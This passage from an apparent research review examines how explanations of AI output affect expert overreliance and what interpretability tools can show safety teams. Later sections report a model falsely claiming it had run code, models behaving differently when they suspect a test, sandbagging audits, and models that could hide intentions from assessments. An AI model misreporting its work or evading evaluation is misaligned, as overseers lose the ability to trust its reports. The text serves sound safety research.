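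Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people followed wrong advice equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, they followed it less often with explanations. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance more, and so did a larger reward for accuracy. In the last study, people put a higher financial value on explanations that were easy to use or came with hard mazes.

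This theory has stronger support than most of the others because the researchers directly varied the effort required. It could also explain why so many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. Reading an argument about a law-school question, for instance, may take as much effort as answering the question. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld similarly argue that explanations help only when they let users verify an answer.

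The law-school experiment with ChatGPT-5 complicates this. One group of students saw the model's written reasons, and another saw reasons written by human experts, taken from the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues.

| What students saw | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and experts' reasons | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
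| Answer and ChatGPT-5's reasons | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

ChatGPT-5's reasons made students better at using the AI's right answers and correcting its wrong ones, and the students' accuracy exceeded the AI's 60%. These reasons were also much more helpful than the experts' reasons, so simply having a written argument to read cannot explain the gain. Students may have found it easy to compare a clear argument with the text of the question. Written explanations brought no significant gain in a related experiment with visual puzzles, where participants would have had to translate words into shapes. This interpretation remains uncertain because the two experiments also used different AI models.

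The effort of checking an answer is a better explanation for why people follow wrong advice than for why they become more confident. Someone who knowingly skips a check has no reason to feel surer of the answer. Confidence would rise if the person mistook reading the explanation for checking the answer, which is a form of the illusion of understanding. The practitioners in the 2024 experiment may have done this. The plots gave them a basis for an answer in about four minutes but did not make it easier to find out whether that answer was right.

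### Where the theories disagree

The theories recommend different remedies, and researchers have tested few of them on experts.

| Theory | What should help | Evidence from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of explanatory depth | Asking users to predict the model's output and showing them their score | None with AI explanations in these experiments |
| Mere presence | Removing explanations that carry no information | Little effect of a placebo on clinicians |
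| Faith in numbers | Using fewer numbers, or saying what they mean | One study that included people with an AI background |
| Confirmation bias | Asking for evidence against the first interpretation | Comments and an indirect comparison among practitioners |
| Limited attention | Making users work for the answer | Lower accuracy with ready-made plots among practitioners |
| Cost of checking | Making answers easier to verify | Factory workers' success with heat maps fits, but did not test it |

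The sharpest disagreement is about how much effort a tool should demand from its users. It should demand more if the main problem is limited attention, but less if the main problem is how hard it is to check the AI's answers. Both views could be right about different parts of the task, since a tool can make users commit to their own answer first and then make the AI's answer easy to verify.

An experiment could separate the illusion of understanding from the effort of checking by making an explanation easier to read but no easier to verify. If the illusion is at work, people should become more confident but no more accurate, whereas if only the effort of checking matters, there is no reason to expect confidence or accuracy to change. A second version could add a direct way to verify the answer, such as the photograph of a faultless circuit board that the factory workers had beside each heat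 map.

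## How far the experiments carry over to real expert work

Most of these experiments used tasks designed for the study, and many did not measure the decisions experts make at work. The choice of measure can change which explanation looks best. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues showed this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) by evaluating the same two kinds of explanation in several ways.

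### The same explanations, judged differently

The researchers simulated an AI that classified photographs of meals by whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. It classified 18 of 24 meals correctly. One kind of explanation showed four meals that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. Both could reveal a mistake. For one meal, the list included avocados and bacon where the photograph showed apples and beets.

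In the first experiment, 183 online workers did a proxy task in which they knew whether each meal was fatty and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people made the decision themselves. Of these, 18 had no help from the AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 also saw explanations, one kind for half the meals and another kind for the rest.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
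|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |

Buçinca and colleagues found no difference between the explanations in how well people predicted the AI. People making real decisions preferred the ingredient lists but accepted more wrong advice with them, so a developer who relied only on prediction or preference would have missed this problem. Each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, but the main results were the same when the researchers repeated both experiments.

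People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than those who saw only recommendations (3.56 against 3.17) and were also more accurate (74% against 68%), so their extra trust was not clearly misplaced. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.02 implies, because the researchers treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. They also don't report how people without explanations handled wrong advice, so we can't tell from this experiment whether either kind of explanation helped or hurt people when the AI was wrong.

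Eleven people made the same decisions in person while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud made participants study the explanations more closely. However, most of the 11 were graduate students, who may have differed from online workers in other ways. If the researchers are right, the data scientists who thought aloud in the bank study and the Titanic study may have been more careful than they are at work.

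### Why predicting a model differs from using its advice

In a proxy task, people have to predict an AI's output, so they have a reason to read its explanation closely. People who have to make a decision can skip the explanation and follow the recommendation or their own judgement. Proxy tasks therefore measure what people can learn from an explanation when they pay attention to it, and probably understate how often people follow wrong advice when they don't.

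Predicting an AI's output and deciding whether to follow it also call for different responses to a mistake. If the AI mistakes beets for bacon, someone predicting its output should answer that it will call the meal fatty, but someone using its advice to judge the meal should reject that advice. A person may do well at the first task and not the second. In the apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's prices but corrected its largest error less than people who saw no formula.

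Some researchers now use another kind of proxy, replacing human participants with AI models. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce two human experiments on explanations this way. In one experiment, the AI models did so well without advice that it could improve their results only a little, which was not true of the original participants.

### What explanations do on average

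Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor the type of participant made a significant difference, and the researchers suggest that the field put less emphasis on both.

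The evidence does not fully support that recommendation. The analysis measured overall performance, which can hide a change in how people handle wrong advice. The experiments with explanations also differed in other ways from those without.

A newer analysis by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), is more favourable to explanations. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This may be because a language model's explanation often contains information about the answer. But the researchers call the comparison exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested.

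### Short sessions without feedback

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback.

When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback may let people learn which explanations go with mistakes. However, no study had varied feedback experimentally, and only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both.

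If Berger and colleagues are right, short experiments overstate overreliance among experts who soon learn whether their decisions were correct. The experiments would be a better guide to work where feedback is late or missing. A judge who jails a defendant, for example, never learns whether that person would have returned to court. Short experiments also cannot test whether people stop checking a reliable system after months of using it, which would make overreliance worse at work than in the laboratory.

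### Low stakes

People might think harder when mistakes are more serious. Johnson (2026) tested this in *Raising the Stakes* with 52 online workers, who looked for an invented bone disease in pictures of block-shaped creatures. They judged 40 pictures alone and then again with advice from an AI that was wrong on 12 of them. For one group, the disease was life-threatening and accuracy could earn a £4.50 bonus. For the other, the disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50.

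With AI help, the high-stakes group took longer but made more mistakes on the pictures that the AI got wrong. Johnson's estimates imply that extra time made no difference to whether this group resisted wrong advice, although he concludes that they deferred to it more the longer they deliberated. In the low-stakes group, each standard deviation of extra time roughly tripled the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice. In the high-stakes group, it multiplied those odds by 3.09 × 0.32, or about 1.

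Participants in this experiment saw no explanations. In the maze studies, where they did, a larger reward reduced overreliance, perhaps because people could use the explanations to check the answer. Low stakes could therefore bias results in either direction, and a reward of a few pounds doesn't reproduce the stakes of a decision that puts a patient's life at risk.

Evidence from real work is scarce. In their review of medical imaging studies, Ud Din and colleagues describe one that put an AI with heat maps into a working emergency department. The model was accurate, but the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses. Experiments that show people advice on every case may overstate how much busy experts rely on it.

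### Frequent errors and planted defects

An AI that is right 99% of the time would give researchers almost no wrong advice to study in a ten-minute session, so they use weak models or simulate an AI, as seven of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis did. The simulated AI that judged meals was wrong 25% of the time, while the AI in the circuit-board experiment was wrong on 2.5% of the boards.

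Frequent AI mistakes in experiments may teach participants to be careful, so the experiments may understate how often experts would follow wrong advice when it is rare. But the experiments overstate the number of bad decisions. Someone who follows 40% of wrong advice makes ten such mistakes in 100 cases if the AI is wrong on 25 of them, while someone who follows all of its advice makes only two if it is wrong on two.

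Some researchers also make sure the AI's early answers are correct. Johnson made the first six correct for every participant, which may encourage more reliance than an early mistake would.

Planted defects create a similar conflict. Researchers often choose defects that a careful person could spot, such as the age spike or a model's focus on bones, so experts probably miss subtler ones more often. But some planted defects, such as predicting pneumonia for everyone over 80, also do more damage than most real defects would. And when every model in a study is faulty, as in the census survey, a participant who distrusts all models appears to judge them well.

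### Questionnaires and small samples

In the imaging studies reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues, the results depended heavily on what was measured. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it, and 20 of 22 found that clinicians considered them useful. Only six directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong output. Two found that they did, both using explanations designed for that purpose, and two found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept it. In one of the latter two, clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 86% of the cases it had misclassified.

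Questionnaires make explanation tools look safer than behavioural evidence does. They can also exaggerate overreliance if researchers treat higher reported trust as proof of it. In the Eurovision experiment, people given explanations reported more trust but followed the AI less.

The median imaging study had ten clinicians. Small samples can distort results in either direction. They make it easy to miss a real effect and report that explanations made no difference, but they also exaggerate the effects that reach significance. In *AutoAnalysis*, smaller experiments reported larger gains from AI help.

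Many developers of explanation tools never test them on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers on explainable AI for phrases such as "user evaluation". This left 253 papers, of which 128 had tested an explanation method on people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss an abstract that mentioned only "radiologists" or "participants". Suh and colleagues cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had involved users. The quality of the tests is just as worrying. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some only asked people whether the method was explainable, which favours the tool and would rarely expose overconfidence.

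### Crowdworkers in place of experts

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared how well 47 experts, all trained tutors, and 48 crowdworkers judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. After a short lesson on the subject, everyone judged 20 examples without AI and 80 with AI advice that was right 80% of the time. Some of the advice came with highlights, written reasons or both. The figures below for AI help are averages over all versions of the advice.

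| | Tutors | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Mistakes when the AI was wrong | 70% | 80% |
| Mistakes when the AI was right | 18% | 11% |

The tutors rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, so they were slightly less accurate overall. Written reasons made people more likely to accept advice, whether right or wrong, and did not significantly change accuracy.

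The figures for wrong advice overstate the problem, because the examples were hard and both groups got more than half of them wrong even without AI. The study is also a weak test of expertise, since the tutors, whose average age was 22, were no better than the online workers at the task itself.

Results from studies of clinicians are also mixed. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 of these studies in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*. AI help improved performance about equally for experts and non-experts in nine studies, more for non-experts in six, and more for experts in two. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

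Experts therefore probably accept wrong advice less often, and reject right advice more often, than experiments on crowdworkers suggest. These experiments may also understate the benefits of AI, since in *AutoAnalysis* crowdworkers gained less from its help than other participants did.

### Whether expertise protects

The table lists the main human studies, first those on people who know machine learning, then subject experts, then the general public. The last column shortens the three claims to "worse", "not protected" and "misread".

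| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison without explanation | Measured | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues, 2020 | 11 data scientists, 197 survey respondents | Judge an income model | No | Faults found, reading of plots, ratings | Misread |
| Naqvi and colleagues | 23 data scientists | Answer questions about SHAP plots | No | Accuracy, confidence | Misread, in individual cases |
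| Kaur and colleagues, 2024 | 119 practitioners | Answer questions about an income model | Yes, but people could make their own plots | Accuracy, confidence | Worse |
| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | 37 people, including fraud analysts | Review risky cases | Yes | Accuracy, confidence | None, but confidence rose without accuracy |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | 200 people, a quarter of them in machine learning | Judge dog classifiers | Yes | Deployment ratings | Not fully protected |
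| Lakkaraju and Bastani | 41 law students | Judge a bail model | No, but some saw the model itself | Willingness to deploy | Worse than seeing the model |
| Jabbour and colleagues, 2023 | 457 hospital clinicians | Diagnose with a biased model | Yes | Accuracy | Not protected |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 220 prescribers | Choose antidepressants | Yes | Quality of choice, confidence | Not protected |
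| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | Diagnose from scans | Little or no explanation | Accuracy, advice followed | Worse with ranked lists |
| Senoner and colleagues | 48 factory workers, 113 radiologists | Find defects or lesions | Yes | Accuracy, advice followed | Radiologists not protected; workers helped |
| Jin and colleagues | 35 neurosurgeons | Grade tumours | Same surgeons, earlier answer | Accuracy | Not protected |
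| Chen and colleagues | 47 tutors, 48 online workers | Judge praise | Yes | Accuracy, advice followed | Worse with wrong advice |
| Bansal and colleagues | 1,626 online workers | Judge reviews, answer law-school questions | Yes | Accuracy | Worse with wrong advice on two of three tasks, but untested |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 online workers | Estimate apartment prices | Yes | Distance from the model's price | Worse on unusual cases |
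| He and colleagues | 306 people | Judge loan applications | Yes | Accuracy, advice followed | Worse with wrong advice |
| Danry and colleagues | 589 people | Judge headlines | Yes | Belief | Worse with deceptive explanations |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 102 online workers | Judge the fat in meals | Yes | Accuracy, trust | None, as accuracy rose |

Clear harm appears mostly in the studies of the general public. This may be because experts are harder to mislead, but the studies of the general public were also often larger and so better able to detect harm.

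Knowledge of machine learning seems to give little protection against overconfidence. Practitioners with ready-made plots did barely better than guessing, and the prescribers who knew most about machine learning were warier of recommendations but did not choose better drugs.

Subject knowledge gives some protection against wrong advice on a single case, as it seemed to for the more expert readers of chest scans. Jackson and colleagues also describe a study in which explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. But subject knowledge did not reliably help hospital clinicians recognise a faulty model, and untrained people gained nearly as much from heat maps of circuit boards as factory workers did.

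Skill with the explanation tool itself is the least studied. The 2024 experiment found only a weak link between time spent with such tools and fewer visually obvious mistakes. In a proper test, researchers would teach a random half of a group to read the explanations, then give everyone both a sound and a faulty model. The closest study that Jackson and colleagues report found that teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust in it, but this does not show whether they became better at spotting its mistakes.

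## What safety teams can infer from these studies

Interpretability researchers know their explanation tools far better than most clinicians know heat maps, but hardly any experiments have tested how well these researchers interpret the tools' output. The results on SHAP plots, heat maps and written explanations therefore apply to safety teams only by analogy.

A safety researcher reading a list of labelled features is in a similar position to a data scientist reading a SHAP plot. Both see a short, plausible summary of a model that is too complex to read directly, and neither can compare the summary with the model's full workings. Both often read these summaries shortly before a release, when their colleagues hope to hear that the model is fine. Some data scientists in this position accepted a spike at age 38 because it seemed to make sense. A researcher who finds a feature label convincing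 may be making the same mistake.

The effect of hoping for a good result is the least tested part of the comparison. Auditing games reward people for catching a bad model, and the auditors in the sandbagging game wrongly accused all three harmless models in the first round. A company testing a model it wants to sell has a reason to judge the model safe, and the games can't show how that motive affects the way people interpret features.

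### How safety teams differ from the people in the experiments

Safety researchers can check an explanation by changing the model, whereas the hospital clinicians had no such way to check a heat map. This difference between the two groups has the best evidence behind it. Activating features labelled "Texas" usually changed a model's answer to "Austin", while activating random features never did. The CHIVE results also apply less to teams that can intervene, because Karvonen and colleagues let their AI agents only read the model's activity. But if a team settles a question by editing the prompt and observing the result, the interpretability tool has helped only if the team got the idea for the edit from it.

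An intervention can also establish an effect without showing why it occurs. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse, according to passages that the commentator Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may behave worse when it does not suspect a test, in which case ordinary tests make it look too safe. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case real misuse would also make it suspect a test. Mowshowitz thought it should not be hard to find out which explanation is right. Researchers also need a specific suspicion to test, so they cannot use an intervention if they have found nothing suspicious.

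Safety teams also have weeks to work, while many participants had minutes, but there is little evidence that more time helps. The auditors in the sandbagging game misjudged four of the five models after 160 working hours. In CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 work overnight on better prompts and settings for each tool, and the tools still did not improve the agents' predictions.

Knowing a tool's flaws can make people more cautious without making their judgments more accurate. The auditors looking for sandbagging had good reason to doubt their probe, but that doubt led them to discount its one useful warning. Experts who distrusted SHAP scored no higher than novices who accepted its output without question.

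Peer review corrects mistakes, but slowly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining mathematical objects such as rotations. One team published an explanation of how these networks worked in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third team showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Each explanation came from careful work on a narrow mathematical task. A team with a release date cannot wait two years to find its mistakes, and discussion within one team may correct fewer of them than peer review does, since the sandbagging auditors also worked together.

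### Critics and defenders of interpretability as safety evidence

In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues present both sides of this dispute and suggest that false confidence may be the "most insidious risk" of studying a model's internals. In one of their examples, a team examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no circuit for deception, but the circuit is in the other 70%. In another, a team studies the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them causes deception, and concludes that the model is safer. A feature outside that set with a harmless-sounding label could still contribute to deception. Even if both teams interpreted every feature they studied correctly, they were wrong to draw conclusions about parts of the model they had not examined.

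Critics can add that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs describe a substitute for the model, so a deception circuit missing from the substitute may still exist in the original. Removing a harmful circuit may not help if a backup pathway takes over. A feature can also stop tracking its concept on unfamiliar text without warning. The work is expensive, and Barez and colleagues warn that it could divert effort from safeguards that reduce risk sooner.

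Defenders reply that behavioural tests have blind spots too, since a model can behave well whenever a prompt looks like a test. Barez and colleagues cite research on models whose deceptive behaviour stayed hidden in standard tests but was detectable in their internal activity. They expect analysis of internal activity to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss. They think it should be one layer of protection among several, alongside behavioural tests, deliberate attacks on the model and, where possible, formal proof. Defenders who take this view do not claim that a sparse autoencoder could certify a model as safe.

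The best examples from defenders of explanation tools are discoveries, which researchers can follow up with an experiment. Critics worry about cases where a tool reports no problem, because researchers then have nothing to follow up.

The case for several layers also depends on people staying careful with the other layers after one gives a clean result. The fact-checking experiment gives some reason to doubt that they will, since participants who saw explanations were less likely to open all the evidence. Those participants were not safety researchers, but a safety team would be doing something similar if it shortened its behavioural tests after seeing nothing worrying in the model's features.

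### How Anthropic uses internal readings in its system cards

For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, a public report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools. *White-Box Interpretability*, which summarizes the methods Anthropic used on the later Claude Mythos Preview, lists feature labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless actions for a user and, according to interpretability analyses, is aware at the time that they are transgressive. Such labels and claims attribute motives to a model, and nobody has an independent record of those motives to check them against.

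Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, explains how the company obtained its readings:

1. Anthropic's monitoring flagged transcripts of the model's behaviour as concerning.
2. An investigator based on Claude read the transcripts with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns internal activity into short descriptions. It looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written, or went beyond it.
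3. Claude grouped the findings into patterns of behaviour, and people reviewed the groups.

In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that the second version won decisively "in my runs". It had no tools for running code, so the transcript alone shows that the report was false. The NLA's descriptions at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", which suggests that the model was aware of this as it wrote. That is harder to confirm, because the activity might reflect only the fact that no code had run.

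The second example is a long simulated conversation with a user who had grown dependent on the model. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. The NLA's explanations described the conversation as a graded exercise at several points, although nobody had mentioned grading. This reading has more support because the NLA's developers treat such repetition as a sign of reliability, and because much later the model's written reasoning briefly raised the possibility that the scenario was a role-play or a test.

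Anthropic concludes that the patterns resemble those in earlier models and that none indicates a significant misalignment concern. It says that all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model and that monitoring had already flagged the transcripts. It warns that a sufficiently clever model could fool its assessments by hiding its intentions. The card gives no error rate for the NLA readings and no comparison with investigators who had only the transcripts, so readers cannot tell how much the NLA contributed.

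The choice of transcripts weakens the NLA as a separate layer of protection, because if it is used only on those that monitoring has flagged, it cannot catch what monitoring misses. However, Anthropic's summary of the alignment assessment relies on automated audits of behaviour, monitoring of real use and external testing, and does not mention the NLA. The company also has a good reason to look inside the model, because the model is among the best it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. A card for the next version followed in November, and the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) includes a section on that model's internals.

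### What a clean report is worth

How much a clean report should reassure a team depends mainly on the tool's recall, the share of real problems it finds. Barez and colleagues name recall as a priority for auditing models. For auditing, they suggest behavioural tests, probes and automated auditing, while they list sparse autoencoders and circuits under monitoring.

Suppose 10% of models have a hidden problem and the tool raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. The table shows results for 1,000 models, first with a tool that finds 30% of real problems and then with one that finds 90%.

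| | Tool finds 30% | Tool finds 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Problem, alarm | 30 | 90 |
| Problem, clean report | 70 | 10 |
| No problem, alarm | 45 | 45 |
| No problem, clean report | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of a problem after a clean report | 70 of 925 (7.6%) | 10 of 865 (1.2%) |
| Chance of a problem after an alarm | 30 of 75 (40%) | 90 of 135 (67%) |

In general, if $p$ is the chance of a problem beforehand, $s$ the share of problems the tool finds and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

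$$P(\text{problem} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

With the weaker tool, a clean report lowers the chance of a problem only from 10% to 7.6%. A reader who believes that the tool finds 90% of problems will conclude that the chance is 1.2%. If the company released all 925 models with clean reports, this reader would expect about 11 of them to have a hidden problem, but 70 would. A team that shared this belief and released models only when it thought the risk was below 5% would wrongly release every model with a clean report.

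This reader read the report correctly but is overconfident about the tool, and reading the features more carefully would not correct this. An alarm from the weaker tool raises the chance of a problem from 10% to 40%, so the tool is worth having even though the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that there is no problem.

With the weaker tool, a team would need eight clean reports to bring the chance down to 1.2% or less, and the searches would have to miss problems independently of one another. Eight searches with the same sparse autoencoder wouldn't meet that condition, because they would all miss any problem it can't detect.

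The 30% is an assumption, and it differs from the 30% in the survey's example, which is the share of computations examined. A team that examines 30% of a model might find far fewer than 30% of the model's problems, because it can overlook problems in the part it examined. No one has shown that safety researchers believe their tools find 90% of problems. The calculation estimates the harm such a belief would cause, and a team can avoid that harm only by measuring what its tools miss.

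### Safeguards that teams have tested and ones they have only proposed

| Safeguard | What it can expose | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written predictions before an intervention | Explanations fitted to the result afterwards | Some researchers fix labels first; benefit to readers untested |
| Random-weight controls | Labels that score well without learning | Tested on labels, not on readers |
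| Blind trials with planted and clean models | Missed problems and false alarms | Tested with a few human auditors |
| Comparison group without the tool | Whether the tool adds anything | Tested, mainly with AI agents |
| Recorded confidence | Overconfidence | Recorded in small games, one of which rewarded exaggeration |
| A statement of how much the team examined | Claims that go beyond the search | Proposed |

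Comparison groups have already revealed that several promising tools gave AI auditors little or no help. They also show why a team should test a tool together with whoever will read its output. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues refined the tools by checking whether their output was informative about the hidden behaviour, but tools that did well on these checks often failed to help the investigator.

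AuditBench cannot be used to measure a false-alarm rate, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. An investigator that flagged every model would not be penalised. Blind trials also need models without a planted behaviour, and auditors should not know how many there are. Even then, planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones, so the share a tool finds in a trial is probably higher than the share it would find in practice.

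Before suppressing a feature, a researcher can easily write down which answers should change, by roughly how much, and what result would count against the feature's label. A written prediction makes it harder to explain away a surprising result, as some data scientists did with the odd-looking census plots. It is unknown whether writing predictions down makes safety researchers more accurate.

Barez and colleagues propose that reports state what share of the model a team examined and with which tools. A team would then write that it found no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than claim that none exists. They also recommend testing safeguards against attackers who know exactly how the safeguards work. Both proposals seem sensible, but precise wording may not prevent overconfidence. Most of the law students who saw a misleading explanation trusted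 the bail model despite a warning about the explanations' limits.

### An experiment on interpretability researchers

A direct test of overconfidence would need more readers than the three experts who sorted features in the *DECODE* study. Suppose 60 interpretability researchers from several organisations each read 30 features in mixed order, 20 from a trained model and 10 from a copy with random weights. They see example passages for every feature. For a random half of the features, each researcher also sees a label written by a language model, so some researchers read each feature with its label and others read it without.

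The researchers first write their own description of each feature. They then answer four yes/no questions and give their confidence in each answer, from 50% to 100%. Two questions are about whether the feature will be active on new passages, including near misses such as "state" for a feature that seems to cover words starting with "sta". The other two are about whether strengthening the feature will make a particular output more likely. Finally, the researchers estimate the chance that the feature came from the trained model. The organisers run the passages and interventions to get the right answers to the four questions, and no participant sees these answers in advance.

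Payment should reward honest probabilities. One suitable rule pays

$$1 - (q - o)^2$$

for each of the four answers, where $q$ is the stated probability that the answer is right, and $o$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who has a 70% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average by saying 70% and only 0.73 by saying 95%. The sandbagging game lacked this protection.

The main result would be average confidence minus accuracy over 7,200 answers. If this gap varied between researchers by about 12 percentage points (one standard deviation), the study would estimate the average gap to within about 3 points. Comparing features with and without labels would show whether labels cause overconfidence by widening the gap, and whether they lower accuracy. If labels don't help readers recognise features from the random-weight copy, they don't protect readers from being misled by those features.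 The written descriptions would show separately how often people misread a feature.

Before starting, each researcher could take a minute to estimate what share of hidden problems their usual tools would find. A blind trial of the same tools on models with and without planted problems would then measure that share. Teams could use both figures in the calculation for a clean report.
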